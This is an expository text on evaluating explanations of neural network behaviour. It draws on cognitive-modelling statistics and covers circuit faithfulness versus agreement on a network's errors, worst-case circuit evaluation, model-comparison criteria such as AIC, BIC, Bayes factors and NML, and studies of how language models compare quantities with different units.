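A researcher whose explanation is far below the ceiling can look for a better rule that uses the same features. If the explanation is already close to the ceiling, only new features, such as the order of the quantities, will help.

When studying people, researchers can often measure the ceiling directly. If many people answer the same question, the average or most common answer is the best prediction for that question, and the accuracy of a lookup table of these predictions approximates the ceiling. By this standard, cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, is 92 percent complete, despite a mean squared error of 68.43. Most of that error arises because people value the same gamble differently, which no theory that considers only the gamble could predict. One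 account of how people try to imitate coin tosses cut the prediction error by only 0.0008 but was still 14 percent complete, because so little of the behaviour was predictable.

The 2019 version of the paper shows how raw error can mislead. An account of how people play unfamiliar games mispredicted 49 percent of choices in one set of games and 44 percent in another, but it was about equally complete in both, at 68 and 67 percent, because the lookup table's error also dropped from 41 to 34 percent. In a third set, where one move was clearly better than the others against a random opponent, the account was 97 percent complete. An explanation's completeness therefore depends on the inputs it is tested on, and can change a great deal with a different set.

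A lookup table helps little with a network whose inputs seldom repeat. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) describes the alternative, which is to train a flexible learning algorithm on the same features and estimate the ceiling from its score on new data. This estimate may be too low, because a better algorithm or more data might predict better. If so, the explanation would look more complete than it is. Liang suggests varying the amount of training data to see whether the score is still rising.

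Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive and Interpretable*, used such a ceiling to find what was missing from an account of human learning. In their data, people chose 150 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. The researchers fitted a standard learning model and a flexible neural network to the choices of 825 people, then tested both on 60 others. The neural network predicted better. When it made its own choices, it also reproduced human patterns that the standard model did not, such as how many times in a row people pick the same option. The researchers then replaced the parts of the standard model with learned ones, one by one, until the gap in prediction closed. Some of the gap came from a tendency to choose in ways unrelated to reward.

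These ceilings are all for predictions of people's choices, but a researcher could calculate one for a network in the same way, by training a flexible predictor on the number and unit cues alone and measuring how far the weighted sum of the two falls short of it. An account can also reach high completeness because it has enough adjustable parameters to imitate a lookup table. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) therefore scores a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows, not only on the best-fitting one.

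### Circuits that leave out a network's mistakes

Researchers who study circuits already use a ratio with the same form as completeness. They first run the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, which means that they replace the outputs of those components with values that carry no information about the particular input. They then measure the average margin by which the correct answer beats its strongest rival. If m_C is this average for the circuit, m_M for the full network and m_∅ for an empty circuit, the normalised faithfulness is

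$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m_M - m_\emptyset}$$

F compares averages. A circuit can therefore get an F close to 1, usually taken as a sign of success, by favouring the correct answer about as strongly as the network does on average, even if it never makes the same mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how often this happens.

Zhang and colleagues' main task is indirect object identification. A network reads a text such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" and should continue with "Sara". They count the name that GPT-2 small scores higher as its decision. In a second task, a small four-layer network reads a Python function with a half-finished description and picks the next argument name from 14 candidates. They also used six combinations of task and network from a public benchmark. Five use multiple-choice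 science questions, each with one of three larger language models, and the sixth uses subtraction.

They divide the prompts according to whether the full network answers correctly, and measure agreement separately on each part. Error agreement is the share of the network's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly, so a different wrong answer counts as a miss. These are the results for indirect objects when the ablated components output their average values:

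| Circuit | Size | F | Agreement on correct answers | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automated search methods. An edge is a connection between two components. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the network's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, because they usually give the right answer where the network gives the wrong one. An F above 1 means the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the network does.

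All three search methods looked for circuits whose output probabilities resembled the network's, whether the network was right or wrong, so their design did not favour correct answers. Errors were rare in the material they searched, at 135 of 13,000 prompts, but rarity can't fully explain why the circuits reproduced errors less well than correct answers. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38 percent of the search examples, yet a circuit with 1 percent of its edges reproduced 80.3 percent of its correct answers and only 54.4 percent of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect-object task raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

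Results also depended on the ablation method. When the ablated components took their values from another prompt instead of an average, the handmade circuit's agreement with the network rose to 40.6 percent on errors and fell to 91.2 percent on correct answers. On the Python task, with average values, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of the network's errors and slightly fewer of its correct answers, 65.6 percent. With replacement values trained to bring the circuit's output close to the network's, it reproduced 60.0 percent of the errors and about 90 percent of the correct answers. The network is right on only 64.6 percent of these prompts, and each prompt has 13 possible wrong answers. With the trained values, the circuit's overall agreement is about 79 percent, well above the empty explanation's 64.6 percent.

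Circuits may reproduce fewer of a network's errors than its correct answers because errors are often near-ties. Ablation disturbs the network's scores, and a small disturbance is enough to reverse a near-tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer given by a similar margin. On the science questions, this sometimes accounted for the whole gap. A circuit with 2 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0 percent of all correct answers and 54.9 percent of errors, but only 46.7 percent of the matched correct answers. On the indirect-object task, near-ties did not explain the gap. The handmade circuit reproduced 94.9 percent of the matched correct answers and 14.8 percent of the errors, and a gap remained for every circuit and ablation method they tried.

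### A repair and what it costs

If the circuit found by hand leaves out whatever causes the network's errors, adding the missing parts should make the circuit reproduce those errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the text, and selected 63. They then froze the enlarged circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the network had answered wrongly. Agreement with the network on its errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on its correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent.

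The next table compares both circuits with the explanation that the network always answers correctly. The counts are calculated from the percentages, and the last column gives κ, calculated from the counts.

| Explanation | Matches on 25,775 correct answers | Matches on 225 errors | Overall agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The network answers correctly" | 25,775 | 0 | 99.1% | 0 |
| Original circuit | 25,605 | 32 | 98.6% | 0.14 |
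| Repaired circuit | 25,499 | 169 | 98.7% | 0.50 |

The empty explanation has higher overall agreement with the network than either circuit. The repair recovers 137 errors and loses 106 correct answers, so it changes overall agreement by only a tenth of a percentage point. If we take the empty explanation as the floor, both circuits have negative completeness. But the repaired circuit clearly captures something about this network that neither the unrepaired circuit nor the empty explanation does, as its κ shows. That κ could not have exceeded 0.67, because the repaired circuit gives 445 wrong answers and the network gives only 225.

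The original circuit has 26 heads at particular positions, and the repair more than triples that number. Adding components was bound to bring the circuit closer to the full network, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random additions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors, with a median of 29. Part of the gain comes from adding almost anything, but most of it depends on which heads they added. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding their limit of half a point.

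A simpler way to make a circuit produce more errors is to add a constant to the score of the repeated name ("Courtney" in the example). The circuit then chooses that name more often, whatever the prompt. This serves as a control because it restores none of the missing computation. With a constant that lost as many correct answers as the repair did, the original circuit reproduced only 20.4 percent of the network's errors. So the restored heads do carry information about which prompts the network gets wrong.

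Other attempted repairs failed this control. When Zhang and colleagues set the ablated components to values taken from prompts that the network gets wrong, circuits reproduced more of the network's errors, but shifting the output did at least as well. For one network on the science questions, shifting the output by a separate constant for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and agreement on correct answers from 59.3 to 70.3 percent. A better score after such a correction therefore does not show that the circuit correctly describes the network's steps.

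Zhang and colleagues also traced how the omitted heads produce the wrong name in the 137 recovered errors. In the original circuit, one group of heads detects the repeated name and steers a second group away from copying it. The omitted heads, once restored, add information about the object that changes hands. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the first group's output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to influence the choice of name partly by weakening the signal against copying the repeated name, though they did not identify which property of the object matters.

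### The worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argued in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that researchers should examine the inputs on which a circuit does worst as well as its average performance. They tested published circuits for indirect objects, for the Python task, and for a "greater-than" task in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied values for the ablated components, giving a million pairs.

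They measured the difference between the network's and the circuit's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log-likelihood lost by using the circuit's probabilities instead of the network's own to predict answers sampled from the network, and it is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
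|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python arguments | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer was the same as the network's. For the indirect-object circuit, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when romantic objects appear. Their data contained only eight different objects, so they could not tell how widely this explanation applies. The bone in the later example suggests that the object need not be romantic.

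Percentiles help because a rare failure hardly affects an average. By one calculation, about 1,050 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 95 percent confidence. A similar guarantee for the single worst input would require testing every possible input. Researchers also have to test any pattern they notice among the worst cases. If two of the ten worst involve necklaces, for example, they still have to check whether misses are more common with necklaces in general.

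### Testing whether the misses are systematic

In the example of ninety matches against eighty-five, explanation A misses 10 decisions out of 100, and its overall agreement is the same wherever those misses fall. Suppose 80 of the inputs are ordinary pairs of lengths and 20 are pairs in which the number and unit cues conflict. If A misses 8 ordinary pairs and 2 conflicting ones, a constant error rate of 10 percent describes its misses exactly. If all 10 misses are among the conflicting pairs, A is always right about ordinary pairs but right about only half of the conflicting ones, which is no better than chance.

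A likelihood-ratio test can tell these cases apart. It compares the log-likelihood under one constant error rate with the log-likelihood when each type has its own rate:

$$G^2 = 2\big(\ln L_{\text{separate}} - \ln L_{\text{constant}}\big)$$

The log-likelihood with a constant rate of 0.10 is −32.5, wherever the misses are. If all ten are among the 20 conflicting pairs, the separate rates are 0.5 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, and the log-likelihood is 20 ln 0.5, or −13.9. G² is then about 37. The second account has one more adjustable rate than the first, so if the true rate were constant, G² would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

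| Misses among the 80 | Misses among the 20 | G² | Constant rate rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 2.4 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 37.3 | Yes |

The chi-square approximation is rough with so few misses, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion about the last row. If ten misses were scattered at random over 100 inputs, all ten would fall among a given 20 about once in 94 million tries.

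Moshagen and Hilbig describe a real case from research on people. When people judge which city is larger, the rule "choose the city you have heard of" often predicts more than 80 percent of their choices. But people mostly follow the rule when the city they have heard of is larger, and depart from it when it is not. If the departures were random slips, they would not depend on the true populations, so people must be using something else they know about the cities.

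Researchers have to define the types by the inputs, preferably before looking at the misses. Someone who tries fifty ways of sorting the inputs will probably find one that appears to matter. Sorting by whether the network was right, as Zhang and colleagues do, serves a different purpose. Because of how the empty explanation makes its predictions, all its misses are errors by the network, and this would be true even if the errors were scattered at random. To find out whether the indirect-object circuit's misses are systematic, a researcher could instead sort the prompts by object.

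If the test rejects a constant error rate, the strategy may still be correct, because its errors may become more common as the options get closer in value, as they do under a softmax. A second strategy could also produce the misses, but establishing that takes further tests. If a network always selects its most probable output, its misses are not random, and some description of the inputs would separate them perfectly from the matches. A low G² then means only that the input types the researcher chose do not provide that description.

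### Absolute and relative fit

G² measures absolute fit, which is how well an explanation describes the data, regardless of how well others do. Comparing the log-likelihoods of A and B measures only relative fit, and one will nearly always be higher even if both explanations are badly wrong.

Moshagen and Hilbig tested the method of Bröder and Schiffer on 1,000 simulated people whose strategy was not among the candidates. They kept the same three types of pair and the same candidates: take-the-best, weighted adding and equal weights. The simulated people checked the cues in order and chose the first option to collect three positive ones. The method wrongly classified 43 percent of them as users of weighted adding and 42 percent as users of take-the-best. In over 99 percent of cases, the best-fitting candidate's lead over the second-best was large enough to count as positive evidence by the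 usual convention.

The unlisted strategy makes the same choices as both winners on types 1 and 3, and guesses on type 2, where neither option has three cues. With a 10 percent rate of slips, each winner mispredicts about 10 percent of choices on types 1 and 3, and 50 percent on type 2. The average is 23 percent, below the usual cap of 30, so the cap does not rule out either winner. A test of absolute fit detects the uneven errors. When Moshagen and Hilbig added one, the method correctly left 95.5 percent of the simulated people unclassified, but it also failed to classify between 6 and 10 percent of the people who did follow a listed strategy.

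Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, recommend a different absolute test. Researchers should pick the effect they want to explain, have the fitted account generate its own decisions, and reject it if those decisions don't show the effect. Their example is a game in which one of two symbols gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap after 15 rounds. They simulated a player who learns from rewards, and fitted two simple accounts to its choices. "Repeat the last choice" predicted them better than "stay after a win, otherwise switch", even though it does not use rewards. It did well only because the fitting procedure supplied the player's actual previous choice on every round. When it had to generate its own choices, it did not adapt to the swap at all.

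Copying the previous choice can also predict well when a language model makes a hundred choices in a row with the history in its prompt, as in the study by Horowitz and Plonsky. If each question comes in a fresh prompt, there is no previous choice to copy, and generating decisions is the same as predicting them. Even then, an explanation should reproduce the effects found in the network's behaviour. For example, an explanation of how a network compares lengths should be less accurate on close pairs, as the network is. One that always gives the correct answer does not show this effect, however often it agrees with the network.

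A serious objection to all such tests is that every simple account will fail them given enough data. Suppose an explanation's error rate is 9 percent on one type of input and 11 percent on another, and half the inputs are of each type. With 1,000 inputs, G² is about 1.1, and the explanation passes. With 100,000 inputs, G² is about 111, and the test overwhelmingly rejects the explanation, although its error rates have not changed. In *Lecture 5* of a seminar on cognitive modelling, Bramley quotes the statistician George Box's advice to be "alert to what is importantly wrong" and not to worry about mice when there are tigers about. Moshagen and Hilbig report that several psychologists see little sense in testing a single hypothesis against an indefinite number of unspecified alternatives, and think researchers should compare named rivals instead. *Model comparison, not model falsification*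 (2018) also defends comparison, on the grounds that it can bring together findings that seemed unrelated and help to explain differences between individuals.

Moshagen and Hilbig anticipate part of the objection. When a test has enough data to detect trivial differences, they suggest a stricter threshold for rejection, set so that the risk of rejecting a correct account equals the risk of accepting a wrong one. That helps, but someone must still decide how large a difference is worth detecting.

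The objection is stronger for networks than for people, because researchers can easily test 100,000 inputs. A pass or fail is also less informative. If the network always selects its most probable output, a single repeatable miss proves that the explanation is not exactly true, without any statistical test. Researchers learn more from how large the failure is and where it occurs. Error rates of 9 and 11 percent are minor for most purposes. Rates of 0 and 50 percent, as in the last row of the table, mean that the explanation gives no information about how the network decides a fifth of the inputs, even if a rival explanation has a lower overall score.

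## How are rival explanations compared when some are more flexible?

Explanation A, which matches 90 of a network's decisions on 100 inputs, has a log-likelihood of about −32.5. A table that lists the network's decision on each input has a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible, because it gives every observed decision a probability of 1. But a table built this way would fit perfectly whatever the network decided, so its fit is no evidence that it describes how the network works.

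Usually, one explanation is only somewhat more flexible than its rival. For example, one might have a single error rate while the other has a separate rate for each type of input. If the separate rates are set equal, the two explanations are identical, so the more flexible one never fits worse. It usually fits slightly better, even if the extra rates correspond to nothing in the network. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this advantage.

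### Counting parameters

The two most familiar corrections are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln \hat L + 2k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln \hat L + k\ln n$$

Here L̂ is the likelihood with the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and n is the number of trials. Lower scores are better.

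AIC estimates how well an explanation would predict new decisions. A useless parameter adapts to accidents in the data, which raises the log-likelihood of those data by about half a unit on average. It lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large set of new data by about the same amount. The fit therefore overstates predictive success by about one unit per parameter, and AIC subtracts that unit. (The factor of −2 is a convention.)

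BIC instead approximates the probability of the data under the explanation before anyone adjusts its parameters. As the number of trials, n, grows, the range of values that fit the data narrows in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter. A smaller share of the values the explanation originally allowed therefore fits the data, which results in a penalty of ½ ln n units of log-likelihood per parameter.

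Suppose a rival has four more parameters than a simple explanation and raises the log-likelihood by 4 on 100 trials. The better fit lowers both AIC and BIC by 8. AIC adds 2 × 4 = 8 for the extra parameters, so the two explanations tie. BIC adds 4 × ln 100, or 18.4, so the simpler explanation scores better by 10.4. By BIC's approximation, the decisions are about 180 times as probable under the simpler explanation. Four useless parameters would raise the log-likelihood by 2 on average, and by 4 or more about 9 percent of the time.

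AIC and BIC penalise all parameters equally, although some give an explanation much more freedom than others. Hilbig and Moshagen (2014), in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*, show why this matters for the ordered version of weighted adding, which requires only that errors become more common as the options get closer. With three types of input, it has three error rates, the same number as an account that allows any rates. But the three rates must be in one particular order out of six, and none may exceed 0.5, so only 1/48 of all combinations qualify. Both accounts still receive the same penalty, and the unrestricted one always fits at least as well, so the ordered one can never score better on AIC or BIC.

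### Averaging over parameters and over possible data

The Bayes factor doesn't count parameters. It compares the average likelihood of each explanation over all its parameter values, weighted by a prior, which is a distribution that states how plausible each value was before the data came in:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{12} = \frac{\int P(\text{data}\mid\theta_1)\,p(\theta_1)\,d\theta_1}{\int P(\text{data}\mid\theta_2)\,p(\theta_2)\,d\theta_2}$$

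A flexible explanation spreads its probability over many possible results, so each one gets less. In the earlier example, with 8 misses among 80 ordinary pairs of lengths and 2 among 20 pairs with conflicting cues, one error rate fits as well as two. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor favours the account with one rate by 5.4 to 1.

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) does without a prior. It divides the best-fitting likelihood by the sum of the best-fitting likelihoods for every set of decisions that could have occurred:

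$$\mathrm{NML} = \frac{\hat L(\text{data})}{\sum_{\text{data}'} \hat L(\text{data}')}$$

The logarithm of the denominator is the explanation's complexity. The table of decisions can fit each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers with a likelihood of 1, so its complexity is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and its final score is −69.3, the same as for guessing. Explanation A, with its single error rate, has a complexity of about 2.6 and scores −35.1. Limiting its error rate to at most 0.5 lowers the complexity to about 2.0, although it still has one parameter.

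NML also solves the problem with the ordered strategy. With many trials, the ordered strategy's complexity is about 3.9 (ln 48) lower than that of the unrestricted account, so it scores better when the error rates are in the predicted order. Davis-Stober and Brown also use NML to compare strategies with different error models. The sum in the denominator is often too long to calculate, and the usual approximation can be misleading when there are few trials. Hilbig and Moshagen needed at least 27 trials of each type to rank the complexity of their strategies correctly. With 30, their method identified the right strategy for 97.4 percent of simulated people.

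### Predicting decisions left out of the fit

Researchers can also measure predictive success directly, by fitting an explanation to some trials and calculating its log-likelihood on others. When trials are scarce, they leave out one at a time. The resulting score, ELPD-LOO, estimates the expected log pointwise predictive density by leave-one-out:

$$\mathrm{ELPD_{LOO}} = \sum_t \ln P(d_t \mid \text{all trials except } t)$$

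The method predicts each decision by averaging over parameter values, weighting each value by how plausible it is given the other trials. Explanation A's total is −33.5, one unit below its log-likelihood of −32.5, which is about what AIC subtracts for one parameter. The table of decisions has no information about inputs it has not stored, so its predictions are at chance and it again scores −69.3.

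Testing an explanation on held-out trials works only if those trials are not near-copies of the ones used to fit it. Otherwise, an explanation that had memorised the fitted trials would score well. Researchers can avoid this by holding out whole groups of related inputs.

### When the criteria disagree

The next table applies all five criteria to whether two error rates are needed to explain the network's ten misses on these 100 pairs, or one is enough. The columns give the number of misses among the 80 ordinary pairs and the 20 conflicting pairs. The entries are in units of log-likelihood, and positive numbers favour two rates.

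| | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in fit | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| AIC | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| ELPD-LOO | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| BIC | −2.3 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Bayes factor | −1.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| NML | −1.7 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

In the middle column, the criteria based on predicting new decisions favour two rates and the other three favour one. None of these margins is large. The Bayes factor there also depends on the prior. It favours one rate by 1.4 to 1, but if the prior allows error rates only up to 0.5, it favours two rates by 1.4 to 1.

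The choice of criterion has also changed conclusions about people. Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen (2017), in *From information processing to decisions*, compared versions of take-the-best and weighted adding with a constant error rate and with ordered errors. In the ordered version of take-the-best, errors become more common as the person has to check more cues. In the experiment, 104 participants each made 160 choices. A poster on it, *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the results under both NML and the Bayes factor. Under one criterion, 46 percent of participants were classified as using one version of weighted adding and 32 percent as using the other. Switching criteria reversed the two percentages.

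So at least one person in seven changed category. The two percentages add up to 78 under both criteria, and neither criterion assigned more than 3 percent of people to ordered take-the-best. The conclusion that most people combined all the cues holds under both criteria, but the conclusion about whether they made more errors on close choices depends on which criterion is used.

Two criteria that both penalise flexibility can produce different rankings because their assumptions about error rates differ. With many trials, normalised maximum likelihood (NML) gives nearly the same ranking as a Bayes factor whose prior puts extra weight on error rates near 0 and 1, whereas a uniform prior weights all rates equally. This difference applies to each error rate separately, so it matters more for an account with four rates than for one with a single rate.

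### How language models compare quantities

Sasaki and colleagues used held-out scoring to compare explanations of networks. They tested five base models, which had learned only to continue text, and two models trained further to follow instructions. The seven models came from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The questions used metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and both lengths and masses in a mix of metric and imperial units. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to 10,000.

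The explanations differ in what they do with the two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of the two units, s₁ and s₂. On a logarithmic scale, the correct comparison is the sum of a number difference and a unit difference:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{(\log r_1-\log r_2)}_{\text{number difference}} + \underbrace{(\log s_1-\log s_2)}_{\text{unit difference}}$$

When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so Δ is −0.04, which means the second length is larger. An explanation based on signed cues keeps only the direction of each difference, here + and −, and gives each direction a fixed weight. Other explanations use the two converted quantities, the four components separately, or "steps", which record whether a difference exceeds each of a series of thresholds. The largest set combines signs, steps and the identities of the units.

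Sasaki and colleagues fitted each explanation to the network's margins, which measure how strongly it favours one answer. They used 20,000 comparisons to fit the weights and 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, then calculated R², the share of variance explained, on 5,000 new ones. A larger set of cues therefore has no automatic advantage, and R² can be negative if the predictions are worse than predicting the average margin every time. These are the results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest base model. "Close pairs" are those where Δ is between −0.2 and 0.2.

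| Explanation | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Number and unit differences in steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Signed number and unit cues | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Four components in steps | 0.714 | 0.077 |
| Number and unit differences, exact | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Two converted quantities | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Correct comparison | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The signed cues contain less information than the exact differences but predict much better. In close pairs with different units, the two signs are always opposite, so the signed account predicts a preference for whichever cue has more weight. This describes the network's margins well but does not predict which of these pairs the network gets right.

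The largest set of cues gave the best predictions over all pairs, but two signs alone gave better predictions for close pairs. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely reason, because there were 20,000 comparisons to fit. A likelier reason is that Sasaki and colleagues fitted each explanation once, to all pairs together, and then tested it on all pairs and on close pairs. They spread the comparisons evenly over many ranges of Δ, so close pairs made up only a small part of the data. Extra cues that improve the predictions for easy pairs can therefore raise the overall score while making the predictions for close pairs worse. The largest set includes the two signs, so if it had been fitted to close pairs alone, it would probably have predicted them at least as well as the two signs did.

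One published result doesn't fit this account. A set described as containing every step cue scored 0.792 over all pairs and 0.075 on close ones, well below the scores for the number and unit steps it supposedly includes. With so much data, adding cues should hardly lower the overall score, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact scores of the larger sets.

The signed cues might also have won because signs suit the network's S-shaped response, whatever it computes. To check, Sasaki and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the margins from each explanation's variables, which these networks can combine in almost any way. Networks given the exact number and unit differences reached an R² of 0.957 over all pairs and 0.736 on close ones, compared with 0.865 and 0.356 for networks given only the correct comparison. The margins must therefore depend on the two differences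 separately as well as on their sum. The 0.957 is also a ceiling for explanations that use only these two variables, and the signed cues, at 0.817, reach about 85 percent of it.

Cruder features of the written numbers did not account for the result. Explanations that used the first digit or the number of digits, together with the unit difference, reached at most 0.186 on close pairs. The general pattern also held in the other networks that Sasaki and colleagues analysed. In six networks, adding the signed cues to the correct comparison explained 35 to 54 percent of the remaining variance, while adding the two converted quantities explained at most about 2 percent.

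The results for other units were less uniform. Each cell below gives R² for all pairs, then for close pairs, again in Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Units | Correct comparison | Signed cues | All cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial length | 0.647 / 0.021 | 0.810 / 0.710 | 0.871 / 0.650 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 / 0.016 | 0.724 / 0.723 | 0.833 / 0.632 |
| Mixed mass | 0.675 / 0.010 | 0.785 / 0.635 | 0.873 / 0.671 |
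| Mixed length | 0.777 / −0.057 | 0.703 / −0.060 | 0.938 / 0.636 |

The signed cues fail for mixed lengths, where they do worse than the correct comparison on all pairs and explain nothing about close pairs. The sign is the same for an inch against a centimetre as for a mile against a millimetre, which may be too crude when there are eight units. The step version, which keeps some information about size, scored 0.851 and 0.303. Two signs are a good summary for one system of units, but not a general account of how this network compares quantities.

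### Interventions on the number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues also tested the explanations inside the networks with interchange interventions. They took the number difference from one source question and the unit difference from another, and put both into a third question. The explanation predicts the network will choose the first quantity if the two transplanted differences sum to more than zero. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, where the network has just processed the whole comparison.

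Flexibility is a problem here too, because a larger search space makes it easier to find neurons that behave like a given variable. They therefore gave every explanation the same total of 1,024 dimensions of the network's internal state, divided equally among its variables. Chance was 0.5, and these are the average accuracies over three layers when all explanations faced the same test pairs:

| Variables swapped | Interchange intervention accuracy |
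|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 0.891 |
| Two converted quantities | 0.808 |
| Number difference and two separate units | 0.805 |
| Two numbers and two units, all separate | 0.777 |

The four-variable explanation still did worse even with 2,048 dimensions, which gave each of its variables as many dimensions as each variable in the two-variable explanation. Accuracy fell to about chance when Sasaki and colleagues swapped the sources of the number and unit differences or used random combinations of neurons.

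These swaps support a narrower conclusion than the regressions do. The number and unit differences sum exactly to Δ, so an explanation that adds them always gives the correct answer. High accuracy is evidence that the network represents the two differences separately, but not that it keeps only their signs. Sasaki and colleagues say that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one network, and that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

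### When trials are almost free

Psychologists penalise flexibility largely because they have few trials, and a flexible account can fit chance patterns in a small sample. A researcher studying a network can usually run another 100,000 inputs. The advantage of a better explanation grows in proportion to the number of trials, while AIC's penalty stays the same and BIC's grows only with the logarithm of that number.

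Suppose a detailed explanation has four extra parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.001 per trial. At an error rate of 10 percent, that is worth about one more match in 2,200 trials. In units of log-likelihood, the comparison looks like this:

| Trials | Improvement in fit | AIC penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 27.6 |

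AIC favours the detailed explanation after 4,000 trials and BIC after about 20,000. With a million trials, the penalties hardly matter. If the network really has some small extra influence on its decisions, and most networks surely have many, both criteria will keep favouring the more detailed explanation. In some cases researchers can test every possible input, as Pîslar and colleagues did with their 1,000 additions. No new inputs of that kind are then left to predict, so a complete table of decisions is as accurate as any explanation.

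The extreme case is a copy of the network itself, which predicts every decision but explains nothing. It has no adjustable parameters to penalise, because its weights are copied from the original rather than fitted to the decisions. It therefore scores better on every criterion in this section than any explanation that fails to predict a decision.

A preference for simpler explanations therefore needs a different defence, and one is that people have to be able to use the explanations. Someone who knows that a network adds a number cue to a unit cue can work out in advance that it may get a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m wrong. An explanation with hundreds of weights may predict better, but people would need a computer to run it, and could just as well run the network itself. This is a reason to think that simpler explanations are more useful, but not that they are closer to what the network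 does.

The other defence of a simple rule is that it may transfer to kinds of input not used in the fit, where a detailed account tuned to the original inputs might fail. Researchers can test this by fitting an explanation to metric lengths and then scoring it on imperial ones with the same weights. The comparisons by Sasaki and colleagues show that similar cues do well in several systems of units, but they don't show that one set of weights works across those systems. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee transfer. Two signs are simpler than a series of steps, but they did worse on mixed lengths.

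### The best of those entered

NML can only select among the strategies it is given, so it misclassifies people who use an unlisted one, as the older method of classification did. When Hilbig and Moshagen simulated people who used equal weights but ignored the most valid cue, NML assigned 93 percent of them to ordinary equal weights and the rest to guessing. The remedy was to add a candidate that allows any error rate for each type of input. NML penalizes this candidate so heavily for its flexibility that it is selected only when every listed strategy fits badly. With the candidate included, NML correctly left 99.9 percent of the people using the unlisted strategy unclassified, and it still identified 96.8 percent of those who used a listed one.

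In 2026, psychologists published systems that automate the search for new candidate theories. AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, starts with two theories written as programs. Agents built on language models design an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, recruit people online, and replace the theory that does worse. In simulations without noise, the better of the two final theories was nearly indistinguishable from the strategy that had generated the choices. AutoCog also recovered some odd strategies, such as alternating between the options, although two others needed 20 cycles instead of five.

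AutoCog then studied 250 people over five cycles. Its best theory's mean squared error in predicting how often people chose each option fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. One of the final theories is a version of weighted adding that raises each cue's validity to a power that varies from person to person. A power near 0 gives equal weights, a power of 1 gives ordinary weighted adding, and a large power makes the theory work much like take-the-best. This theory covers three of the old rivals, so it is harder to refute than any of them. To guard against overfitting, AutoCog compares the choices that theories generate instead of fitting the theories to people's choices.

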